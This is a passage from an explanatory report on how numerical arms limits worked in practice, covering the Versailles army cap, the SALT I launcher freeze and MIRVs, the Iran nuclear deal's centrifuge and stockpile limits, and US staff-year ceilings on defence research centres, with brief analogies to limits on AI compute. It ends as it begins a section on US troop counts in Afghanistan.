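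The cadre did not suit rapid growth in every respect. The treaty allowed one officer for every 25 men, and at that ratio an army of 550,000 would need 22,000 officers instead of 4,000. When the army expanded, it was extremely short of trained staff officers. Some of the army's experience also had nothing to do with the cap, since, as Lloyd George pointed out in 1919, Germany would have thousands of veteran officers for the next 25 years whatever the treaty required.

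A shortage of weapons also slowed the expansion. The army took about eighteen months to reach Hitler's target of 300,000 men, and in March 1933 it had ammunition for only fourteen days of war with Poland. Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, had argued during the dispute over conscription that the real question was whether Germany surrendered its surplus arms. The slow expansion suggests that he was at least partly right, and that much of the value of the cap on men came from the controls on weapons.

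The cadre helps to explain how Germany could expand its army so quickly once it abandoned the limit. The Allies let this happen even though they knew about it. In October 1933 the French general staff put the German army at about 140,000 men, between the two historians' figures for that autumn. France had already compiled a dossier of violations and asked Britain to check it. The British War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of the evidence, but the Foreign Office would not endorse the dossier because it feared that doing so would harm the disarmament talks in Geneva. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that taking the matter to the League would bring the two countries into direct conflict, and France apparently dropped the matter.

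Hitler seems to have taken the risk of enforcement more seriously than the Allies did. One study that Burns and Urquidi cite argues that he avoided an open breach while France could still respond by occupying the Saar, a valuable coal region that the treaty had separated from Germany. Germany regained the Saar on 1 March 1935, and fifteen days later Hitler announced the army of 36 divisions.

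## SALT I: a freeze on missile launchers

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop adding launchers, the underground silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range nuclear missiles. By 1985 the two countries together had about 8 per cent more launchers than at the end of 1972, but nearly three times as many warheads on their missiles. They had got more out of each capped launcher by fitting several warheads to one missile, much as the German army had got more out of each capped place by training its soldiers to lead.

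### What the two sides froze

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and produced two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a more complete agreement.

The *Interim Agreement*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, froze land-based launchers by barring both countries from starting new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Each could finish those it had already begun. The agreement gives no totals for these launchers. Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*, a Natural Resources Defense Council dataset, lists 1,054 American and 1,547 Soviet ICBM launchers at the end of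 1972. The Soviet number peaked at 1,587 a year later.

For submarines the agreement did set numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine launchers in service or under construction, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

To go beyond 656 submarine missile launchers for the United States or 740 for the Soviet Union, a country had to retire an equal number of ICBM launchers from before 1964, or launchers on older submarines. The United States could gain 54, one for each of its old Titan II missiles, but it kept the Titans and stayed at 656. The Soviet Union could gain 210. It had 209 launchers of its two oldest ICBM types in 1975 and none by the end of 1978.

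The agreement left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. The United States had almost three times as many strategic bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and a lead in multiple warheads. The Soviet side also worried about countries outside the agreement, and its negotiator, Semenov, declared that if America's NATO allies built more missile submarines, the Soviet Union could add submarines too. This resembled the escalator clause of the 1930 London treaty, but the American delegation rejected his declaration.

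### Why they counted launchers

The agreement provided for no inspectors. Each country would check the other by "national technical means", which in practice meant mainly reconnaissance satellites. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. Satellites can photograph silos, which are large and fixed, and submarines, which spend a long time in the shipyard. They can't see how many warheads a missile carries or how many spare missiles are in storage. The negotiators therefore capped launchers, which each side could count for itself.

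Satellite monitoring had an advantage over the Versailles inspections because it required no permission and no liaison officer could delay it. But the number of launchers is only a rough measure of what a missile force can do. A government that counted AI data centres from the air would have the same difficulty, because a building's outline does not show how many chips it holds or how fast they are.

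The agreement put few limits on missile quality. Both countries could modernise and replace their missiles as long as they did not enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. Even that limit left some room for growth, because a silo 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper holds about half as much again. The agreement also banned converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the two delegations could not agree on a definition of "heavy", and the Americans announced their own. The Americans also dropped their proposal to ban mobile ICBM launchers, and said only that they would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

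### Several warheads on one missile

Early long-range missiles each carried one warhead. Designers then built missiles that released two or three warheads over the same area. Many counts treat such a group as a single warhead, because it can attack only one target area.

The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, removed that restriction. The rocket lifts a small manoeuvring stage carrying several warheads, each in its own heat-resistant casing. After the main engines burn out, this stage adjusts its speed and direction and releases one warhead towards the first target. It then adjusts again and releases the next warhead, which can be aimed at a target far from the first, and repeats this until it is empty.

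The American land-based Minuteman III missile carried up to three such warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon carried up to ten. A submarine with sixteen tubes could attack sixteen targets with the older Polaris missile and as many as 160 with Poseidon, but it counted as sixteen launchers either way. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried up to eight in one version and ten in a later one.

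MIRVs also weakened the case for equal numbers of launchers. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each enemy silo and gains nothing from the exchange. A missile with ten warheads might destroy several silos, so a country could have as many launchers as its rival and still fear a first strike.

Norris and Cochran's figures show how far launchers and warheads drifted apart. The freeze did not cover bombers, so the table gives missiles separately:

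| | Missile launchers | Warheads on missiles | Warheads per missile launcher | All launchers, with bombers | All strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1.1 | 2,100 | 5,239 |
| United States, 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2.4 | 2,167 | 7,873 |
| United States, 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 4.3 | 2,022 | 10,608 |
| United States, 1985 | 1,668 | 7,870 | 4.7 | 1,965 | 11,974 |
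| Soviet Union, 1970 | 1,678 | 1,648 | 1.0 | 1,835 | 2,216 |
| Soviet Union, 1972 | 2,050 | 2,005 | 1.0 | 2,207 | 2,573 |
| Soviet Union, 1980 | 2,388 | 6,912 | 2.9 | 2,545 | 7,480 |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | 2,378 | 9,292 | 3.9 | 2,538 | 10,012 |

The freeze held on land, where the Soviet total fell from 1,547 launchers in 1972 to 1,398 in 1980. The Soviet increase came entirely from submarines, through boats already under construction and the permitted swaps. The count of Soviet submarine launchers exceeds 950 partly because it includes old diesel boats whose missiles did not count towards the ceiling.

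The warhead figures are less certain. The National Academy of Sciences used the same series in *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), but the Pentagon's public estimates were lower, at 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972 and 9,200 and 6,000 at the start of 1980. Norris and Cochran include more bomber weapons and generally assume that a Soviet missile carried as many warheads as it could. Their revised edition, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (1997), raises the Soviet total for 1970 by 5 per cent and changes the other three years by less than 1 per cent. All these counts rise steeply.

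### Did the freeze cause the extra warheads?

The freeze may have encouraged the growth in warheads. It capped only launchers, so the obvious way to add striking power was to put more warheads on each missile, as navies barred from building battleships had turned to cruisers.

For the United States, the dates don't fit that explanation. The first Minuteman III went on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine with Poseidon missiles deployed in March 1971. By the end of 1971, about five months before the signing, American missiles already carried 3,108 warheads. The United States had chosen to add warheads instead of launchers, and had kept its launchers at 1,054 for ICBMs and 656 on submarines since 1967, five years before any agreement limited them.

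One original purpose of MIRVs was to overwhelm missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed on the same day as the freeze, limited those defences, but the United States kept fitting MIRVs and the Soviet Union soon began to do so. By then both governments evidently had other reasons to want them.

The freeze could have mattered more to the Soviet Union, which was still building silos. Its first ICBMs with MIRVs appear in the figures for 1975, three years after the signing. A new missile usually takes longer than that to develop, so the work had probably begun before 1972. But once the last silos were finished, the Soviet Union was permitted to strengthen its fixed land-based force only with better missiles, and it did so extensively. The average Soviet ICBM launcher went from one warhead in 1974 to 4.6 in 1985, while the American average on land stayed at about two from 1975.

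Even the Soviet silo programme may have been near its end. The Soviet Union added 308 ICBM launchers in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972. The talks may have contributed to that slowdown, and we can't tell from deployment figures what Soviet planners intended. Most likely, the freeze gave the Soviet Union a stronger reason to expand its MIRV programme but did not start either country's programme.

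### From launchers to warheads

SALT II, signed in June 1979, changed the unit by putting a separate ceiling on missiles with MIRVs. The negotiators had to decide how many warheads each missile carried without looking inside it, so they relied on flight tests, which the other side could observe. They counted the American Trident I missile as carrying seven warheads, the most it had released in tests by 1 May 1979, although it was designed to carry eight. The United States never ratified SALT II, but in 1985 it took the submarine *Sam Rayburn* out of service to stay under the ceiling.

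The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers. It counted each type of missile as carrying a set number of warheads, so the total still depended partly on that counting rule. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a limit of 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The United States was down to 1,968 by December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2019).

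New START, signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites could not verify the warheads, so the treaty required on-site inspections and required both countries to exchange data every six months. The State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2020) lists 1,457 warheads on 675 American missiles and bombers, and 1,447 on 510 Russian ones. Both countries were far below their Cold War totals, though much of the reduction was due to the end of the Cold War.

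Counting warheads also left gaps. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, whereas Norris and Cochran estimate that an American bomber on alert in the Cold War carried about 22 weapons. A limit on deployed warheads does not cover stored ones. The United States now puts one warhead on each Minuteman III, which was built to carry up to three, so it could deploy more warheads without building new missiles. Breakout would therefore take much less time than if the missiles themselves had been removed.

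### After New START

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. Russia also stopped exchanging data, although both countries said they were still keeping to the limits, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) recounts. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left American and Russian arsenals without a binding cap for the first time in more than half a century.

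Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. He called New START a "bad deal" and said he wanted a modernised treaty, and his administration insisted that China take part. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), Axios reported that negotiators had discussed keeping to the limits informally for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that any extension would have to be formal. The two countries did agree to restore high-level military contacts, and Peskov said both saw the need to start arms talks quickly.

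Those talks did not follow. In July a Russian envoy, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning its ability to load extra warheads (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, 2026). The American explanation differs, and concerns Russia's uncapped short-range weapons and China. In August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September Peskov said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

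China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. It wants both countries to make deep cuts before it accepts any limit, as Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. A freeze at present levels would hold China to roughly an eighth of either rival's arsenal, far below the 60 per cent ratio that Japan rejected in 1934. A freeze that left China out would cap the United States while China kept building.

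The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

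## The Iran nuclear deal: a limit on centrifuges

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, left Iran with about 5,000 working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran kept to the main limits for more than three years. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began to drop the limits a year later, and by 2025 Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

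The SALT negotiators had to choose a unit that satellites could count. The Iran deal put inspectors inside the plants, so it could limit things satellites cannot see, such as the model of centrifuge and the enrichment level of the uranium.

### Enrichment and separative work

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel at 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent.

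A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, so the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much separation a machine does, based on both the amount of material and the degree of enrichment.

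Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapon grade comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant keeps all 7, it has to remove about 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 per cent, leaving roughly 190 in total. At 60 per cent about 12 atoms remain, and at 90 per cent about 8. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, enriching to 60 per cent takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade.

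### The limits and how long they lasted

Before the deal, Iran had about 18,000 first-generation centrifuges (IR-1s), half of them running, and 1,000 of a newer model, the IR-2m. These figures come from the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, by Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and got rid of 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile.

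*Annex I*, from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, gives the detailed terms:

| What the deal covered | Limit | Duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz, the main plant | 10 |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | 15 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent | 15 |
| Fordow, an underground plant | At most 1,044 IR-1s, and no uranium | 15 |
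| Tests of newer centrifuges with uranium | Four models, in small numbers | 10 |
| Monitoring of stored centrifuges | Continuous | 15 |
| Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows, key centrifuge parts | All existing and new parts | 20 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | All that Iran produced or obtained | 25 |

Iran could keep its surplus centrifuges, unlike the navies that had to scrap their surplus battleships. It stored them in a hall at Natanz under IAEA monitoring and could take out an IR-1 only as a replacement for one that had failed. Keeping the machines made the cuts easier to reverse, but Iran would have had to reinstall them in front of the inspectors.

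The deal let Iran continue centrifuge research at a slower pace. For ten years Iran could test a single IR-5 and up to ten IR-4s connected together. It could test the IR-6 and IR-8, its most advanced models, in groups that would grow to 30 machines after eight and a half years. It had to remix the enriched and depleted gas from these two models so that the tests produced no usable stock. Engineers, including those at universities, could design new centrifuges by computer simulation but needed approval from a commission of the deal's parties before building a prototype.

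At the end of the eighth year, Iran could start building IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges, up to 200 of each a year. For the first two years it had to leave out the rotors, the parts that spin.

The deal allowed Iran too few centrifuges to fuel a nuclear power industry. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, estimates that it would take about 126,500 IR-1 centrifuges to produce a year's fuel for Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station. The permitted machines could have done about 4 per cent of that work. The American government judged the limits by whether they kept Iran at least a year away from having the material for a bomb.

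### The breakout calculation

That interval is Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Heinonen puts the amount at about 27 kg and the work at about 5,000 SWU, starting from natural uranium. Iran's IR-1s had performed between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year each. The AEI Critical Threats Project (2012) used 0.9, roughly the performance that Iran had demonstrated by then. At that rate:

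5,060 machines × 0.9 SWU a year = 4,554 SWU a year

5,000 SWU ÷ 4,554 SWU a year = 1.1 years, or about 13 months

If each machine managed 1 SWU a year, the answer would be just under 12 months, and at 0.75 it would be nearly 16.

Separative work is enrichment capacity multiplied by time, just as FLOP is FLOP/s multiplied by time, so a limit on centrifuges, like a limit on chips, doesn't limit the total work done over time. Without a limit on its stock of enriched uranium, Iran could have legally run its 5,060 centrifuges for years, stored the reactor-grade product and then used it as feed for a bomb, with most of the separative work already done.

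The Wisconsin Project estimates that one bomb would need about 685 kg of reactor-grade uranium as feed. The deal's 300 kg limit included the fluorine in the gas, so it allowed only 202.8 kg of uranium, less than a third of what one bomb would need. The table shows how much a larger stock or a better machine would have shortened the breakout time. The row for reactor-grade feed is a minimum estimate from the Wisconsin Project (2020). The other rows use the calculation above, with Heinonen's rating of 5 SWU a year for the IR-2m.

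| Centrifuges | Starting material | Time for one bomb's uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s | Natural uranium | 13 months |
| 6,104 IR-1s (Natanz and Fordow together) | Natural uranium | 11 months |
| 6,104 IR-1s | Enough reactor-grade uranium | 2.3 months |
| 5,060 IR-2ms | Natural uranium | 2.4 months |

Either a more advanced centrifuge model or a larger stock of enriched uranium cuts the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb to under three months, so the negotiators had to limit both, as well as the number of centrifuges. SALT had no equivalent of the limit on models.

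Iran would have needed longer than the one-year breakout time to make a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that Iran would still have had to turn the uranium gas into metal, build the weapon and fit it to a missile, which would take several months or longer. The appendix also says that a country is unlikely to break out to make only one bomb.

Other governments, however, would not have had the whole year to respond. Heinonen expected inspectors to notice an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran hid the violation, they might need two months to analyse samples from the plant and another month to confirm the result. He thought this would leave only three or four months for action. Discovering a violation and agreeing on what it means can use up a breakout time that seems long enough, leaving governments no time to act.

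### What the inspectors found

The limits took effect on 16 January 2016. Two years later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018) reported that Natanz had no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and that Iran had not enriched above 3.67 per cent. Iran held 109.5 kg of enriched uranium, a little over half the limit. Inspectors had also counted the 20 centrifuges that Iran took out of storage during the previous quarter to replace broken ones.

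Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily on request. Instruments measured the enrichment level and sent the readings to IAEA offices at the plants, and electronic seals showed whether anyone had opened stored equipment. The agency also monitored the machinery that made rotor tubes and tested the carbon fibre used in them. This work, together with inspections under Iran's wider obligations, cost the IAEA about €9.2 million a year. Some proposals to limit AI chip clusters use such nuclear safeguards as their model.

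The Versailles inspectors had depended on quarrelling governments to overcome German obstruction. The Iran deal set deadlines for resolving disputes over inspectors' access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the agency could not agree within 14 days, the deal's eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, by a vote of five if necessary. Iran then had three days to comply. It could not block the vote alone, but it could refuse to carry out the decision.

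The evidence that Iran observed the limits is very strong for its declared plants and weaker for the country as a whole. In 2018 the IAEA was still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material. American intelligence agencies had long thought Iran would be more likely to build a bomb in a secret plant than in a known one. The monitoring of ore and centrifuge parts was partly a response to this risk, because a secret plant would need its own hidden supply of both.

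### Withdrawal and expansion

Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected partly because the deal did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles, according to *What does Iran want from talks with the US?* (Ricci, 2026). Iran did not expand its programme immediately, and in August the IAEA (2018) again found the number of centrifuges, the enrichment level and the stock within the deal's limits.

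Iran had stayed under the stock limit partly by exchanging enriched uranium for unrefined uranium from Russia. The Associated Press' *Iran's centrifuge use questioned by UN atomic watchdog* reports that the United States ended that arrangement in May 2019. Iran could still have diluted the excess, which the deal also allowed. Instead, on 8 May 2019, exactly a year after Trump's announcement, it began to abandon its commitments in steps. It stopped observing the deal altogether on 23 February 2021.

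Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew first, and that alone shortened the breakout time considerably. In late February 2020, Albright and Burkhard, two analysts who model Iran's enrichment, estimated the breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. At about that time, Iran was still using 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges for production, the number the deal had let it keep installed.

Iran then moved to better centrifuges and higher enrichment, and in April 2021 it started to stockpile uranium enriched to 60 per cent. An analysis in The Cipher Brief (2022) estimated Iran's working capacity in the late summer of 2022 at 16,600 SWU a year, up from 12,600 one quarter earlier. That was more than three and a half times the capacity of the permitted IR-1s, and enough to produce material for one bomb from natural uranium in under four months.

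The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists 82 cascades operating in the main hall at Natanz by May 2025, compared with 30 under the deal. Thirty-one of them used IR-2ms. If each held 174 machines, the size of a full cascade at the pilot plant next door, Iran was running about 5,400 IR-2ms. That is slightly more than the number of IR-1s the deal had allowed, but at their rated performance the IR-2ms would do about six times as much work.

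Iran's total stock had reached 9,247.6 kg of uranium at various levels of enrichment, about 46 times the old limit by weight. Iran had also sped up its production of 60 per cent uranium without adding centrifuges. In December 2024 it began feeding two cascades at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Those cascades, which together had at most 350 machines, then produced more than 34 kg of 60 per cent uranium a month.

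IAEA inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants in 2025 under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, but they had lost most of the extra access the deal gave them. Iran stopped letting them monitor centrifuge production in February 2021 and removed their cameras and other monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA says it can never fully reconstruct how many centrifuges and rotors Iran made in the meantime. Any new cap would therefore have to start from an uncertain count.

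### The strikes of 2025 and the position in late 2026

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* (Murphy and Götz, 2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged several of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

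Just before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* also reports that European governments brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, through a procedure called snapback. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. In October Iran declared the 2015 deal over, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

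The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed on 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the United States and Iran until 17 August to settle the nuclear question, and that they failed to do so. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations.

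On 13 November the IAEA told its members it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* adds that the agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains uranium. Grossi has said that much of the 60 per cent uranium is probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The IAEA has seen regular vehicle traffic at its entrance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

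Neither government seems close to a new limit. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has ruled out sending enriched uranium abroad. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Iran, Russia and China argued at the IAEA's November board meeting that inspections could resume fully only after the attacks and threats ended. The United States and three European governments answered that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in early December that talks were still possible if Washington was serious.

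### Expiry dates and permitted research

The Arms Control Association argued that for more than a decade the deal's limits would keep Iran at least 12 months from having enough material for one bomb, and that further limits in years 11 to 13 would hold its total enrichment capacity steady. Defenders of the deal can point to the inspectors' counts, which matched the assumptions behind the 12-month estimate while the deal was in full operation. Iran's expansion came after the United States had withdrawn, so it is poor evidence that Iran would have broken the limits if the United States had stayed.

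Critics objected to what the deal would allow even if everyone complied. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) examined Iran's long-term plan and found that Iran would build up its IR-2m and IR-4 cascades in years 11 to 13 and apparently face no limit on them after that. The parties had agreed to this in the deal's main text, printed in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, under which the first eight years of research limits lead to a "gradual evolution" of Iran's enrichment.

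Counting from January 2016, the limit of 5,060 centrifuges would have expired in January 2026 and the restraints on IR-2ms and IR-4s in January 2029. The caps on the enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level would have lasted until January 2031, but they could not have preserved a one-year breakout time alone, because ten thousand IR-2ms could make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium in about five weeks. The critics were right about this, so the deal's defenders have to argue that a decade of delay was worth having.

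The Bipartisan Policy Center also warned that stockpiling IR-6s and IR-8s from the eighth year would give Iran a "surge capacity" when the first limits ended. By the end of year ten, Iran could have had 800 of them, still without rotors. Heinonen reported estimates that the most advanced models might be ten to twenty times as efficient as an IR-1. If they were ten times as efficient, 800 of them, once fitted with rotors, would do more work than all 5,060 IR-1s.

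It is harder to say how much the permitted research contributed to the actual growth. Most of the newer cascades in the main hall at Natanz in 2025 used IR-2ms, which Iran had installed in large numbers before 2015 and could not test with uranium under the deal. But all the cascades enriching uranium to 60 per cent that May used IR-4s and IR-6s, which the deal had let Iran keep testing. A stricter ban might have delayed that work. Without a deal, however, Iran could have tested as many of these machines as it liked.

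The deal collapsed before its first important limits were due to expire. If both governments had kept to it, Iran would have reached January 2026 with at most 202.8 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. Instead, about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent was unaccounted for, and inspectors had last seen it seven months earlier.

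## United States ceilings on troops and research staff

Other countries demanded the limits on Germany's soldiers and Iran's centrifuges, but the United States has also capped programmes that its own government funded. Since the 1990s Congress has limited the hours that certain research centres may spend on work for the Department of Defense, and at least one centre has turned down requests as a result. A ceiling on American troops in Afghanistan was much less strict in practice. In 2017 the department disclosed that it had about 11,000 troops there, after reporting 8,400.

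### Staff-years at the defence research centres

The department sponsors ten federally funded research and development centres, which universities and other non-profit organisations run under long-term contracts. RAND runs three of them, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute. The centres can see secret plans and companies' confidential data. In return they do no commercial work and generally don't compete with companies for government contracts.

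Congress limits defence work at federal research centres in "staff years of technical effort". *Federal Research Centers* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, defines a staff-year as nominally 1,810 hours of paid technical work. Two engineers who each spend half the year on defence projects use one staff-year between them, and work by accountants or security guards doesn't count. The government's more usual measure, the full-time equivalent, includes every kind of work. For fiscal year 2021 Congress allowed 6,053 staff-years, or just under 11 million hours, and reserved 1,148 staff-years for the five centres that mainly write studies.

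The complaints behind the ceiling date back to at least 1960, when, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), companies objected to competing with research centres their own government had set up and funded. Members of Congress also disliked the centres' salaries, which were well above civil-service pay. In the mid-1990s Congress capped the centres' defence funding, but only the Software Engineering Institute had a limit on staff, at 250 technical employees.

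Congress introduced the staff-year ceiling during the 1990s. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (2019), Congress was worried that the department was using the centres inefficiently and wanted their limited capacity to go to the most important work. A ceiling in dollars covers both equipment and pay, and inflation makes it tighter every year. But under a ceiling in staff-years, a centre can buy better equipment or hire higher-paid people without using more of its allowance.

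### Did the research ceiling hold?

The ceiling stayed at 5,750 staff-years from fiscal year 2013 to 2017 and rose to 6,030 in 2018, so by 2021 it had grown by about 5 per cent in eight years. Legis1, a news service, reported in 2026 that the ceiling was still in force and that every year since 1993 Congress has also barred the department from creating new centres.

Spending on the capped work grew faster, rising 16 per cent from about $1.9 billion in 2013 to $2.2 billion in 2018. GAO's adjustments for the study centres imply that prices rose by roughly 9 per cent, and the ceiling itself went up by 5 per cent. Together these explain nearly all of the increase, so there is little sign that the centres made up for the limit by using much more expensive staff. The figures for individual centres look similar. Aerospace, which supports space programmes, used 1,518 staff-years in 2019 and 1,520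 in 2021, according to GAO. Over the same period, its defence funding rose from $562.6 million to $604.9 million and its projects fell from 209 to 201.

Some of the centres' work falls outside the ceiling. Projects for two intelligence programmes have their own staff-years and overseers, and the department may not use their funding for ordinary defence projects. Uncapped spending, which covers these projects and major equipment, rose from about $0.8 billion in 2013 to $1 billion in 2018. It therefore seems to have grown faster than spending on the capped work, although the figures are too rounded to show by how much.

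A centre can also leave the capped category. More than 70 defence centres have existed, and most of those no longer on the list gave up the status and continued working. The Army Mathematics Center did this after a bombing in 1970 and kept its Army support. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, another former centre, is now one of 13 university research centres that do similar work for the department but are not subject to the staff-year ceiling. Many of these changes came before the ceiling, so it can't have caused them. It isn't clear that the university centres later took on work displaced by the ceiling either, since their average funding fell by 15 per cent in 2017, to $27 million a centre.

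The ceiling restrained activity. GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2018) reports that officials at the Software Engineering Institute said they declined many requests because of it. The Pentagon office that manages the centres said demand was far above the limit and excess work had to wait for a later year. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* page also says sponsors' yearly requests far exceed the ceiling. Officials who want more staff-years have a reason to stress the shortage, but requests above the ceiling are consistent with the limit having an effect.

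Other organisations might have been able to do some of the refused work. The managing office said there was no legal way to get it done outside the centres. The department may use a centre only for work that others cannot do as effectively, so in principle every project on the waiting list needed one. But the Navy hired a consultant to look for alternatives to its centre, the Center for Naval Analyses. The consultant began with 1,645 candidates and examined 21 closely. All 21 could do the work in their own fields, though none could cover every field the Navy needed. In six of the ten documents that GAO examined, sponsors acknowledged that other organisations could meet some of their requirements. These documents also had to justify awarding contracts without competition, so the sponsors had no reason to exaggerate the alternatives.

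In 1996 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, recommended keeping the centres for work that needed their special qualities and buying the rest competitively. The board's chairman noted "unusually strong adverse reactions" from the officials who used the centres (Defense Science Board, 1996). Subcontracting was a smaller outlet for the centres' work, taking about 7 per cent of their funding, or roughly $83 million, in fiscal year 1995, according to GAO's *Federally Funded Centers* (1996).

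The centres appear to have kept their skills under the ceiling. In 2022 their sponsors still cited technical knowledge, long experience and the ability to keep trained staff as reasons to renew the contracts. It is much harder to estimate how much useful research the country went without, because the sponsors of six centres told GAO that they struggled to measure the centres' effectiveness even on the work they did.

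### Counting troops in Afghanistan

Barack Obama planned to keep 9,800 American troops in Afghanistan at the start of 2015, and in July 2016 he set a lower level of 8,400 for the end of his presidency. His administration authorised exactly 8,448 that November, according to Rediff's *US has 11 thousand troops in Afghanistan, says Pentagon*.

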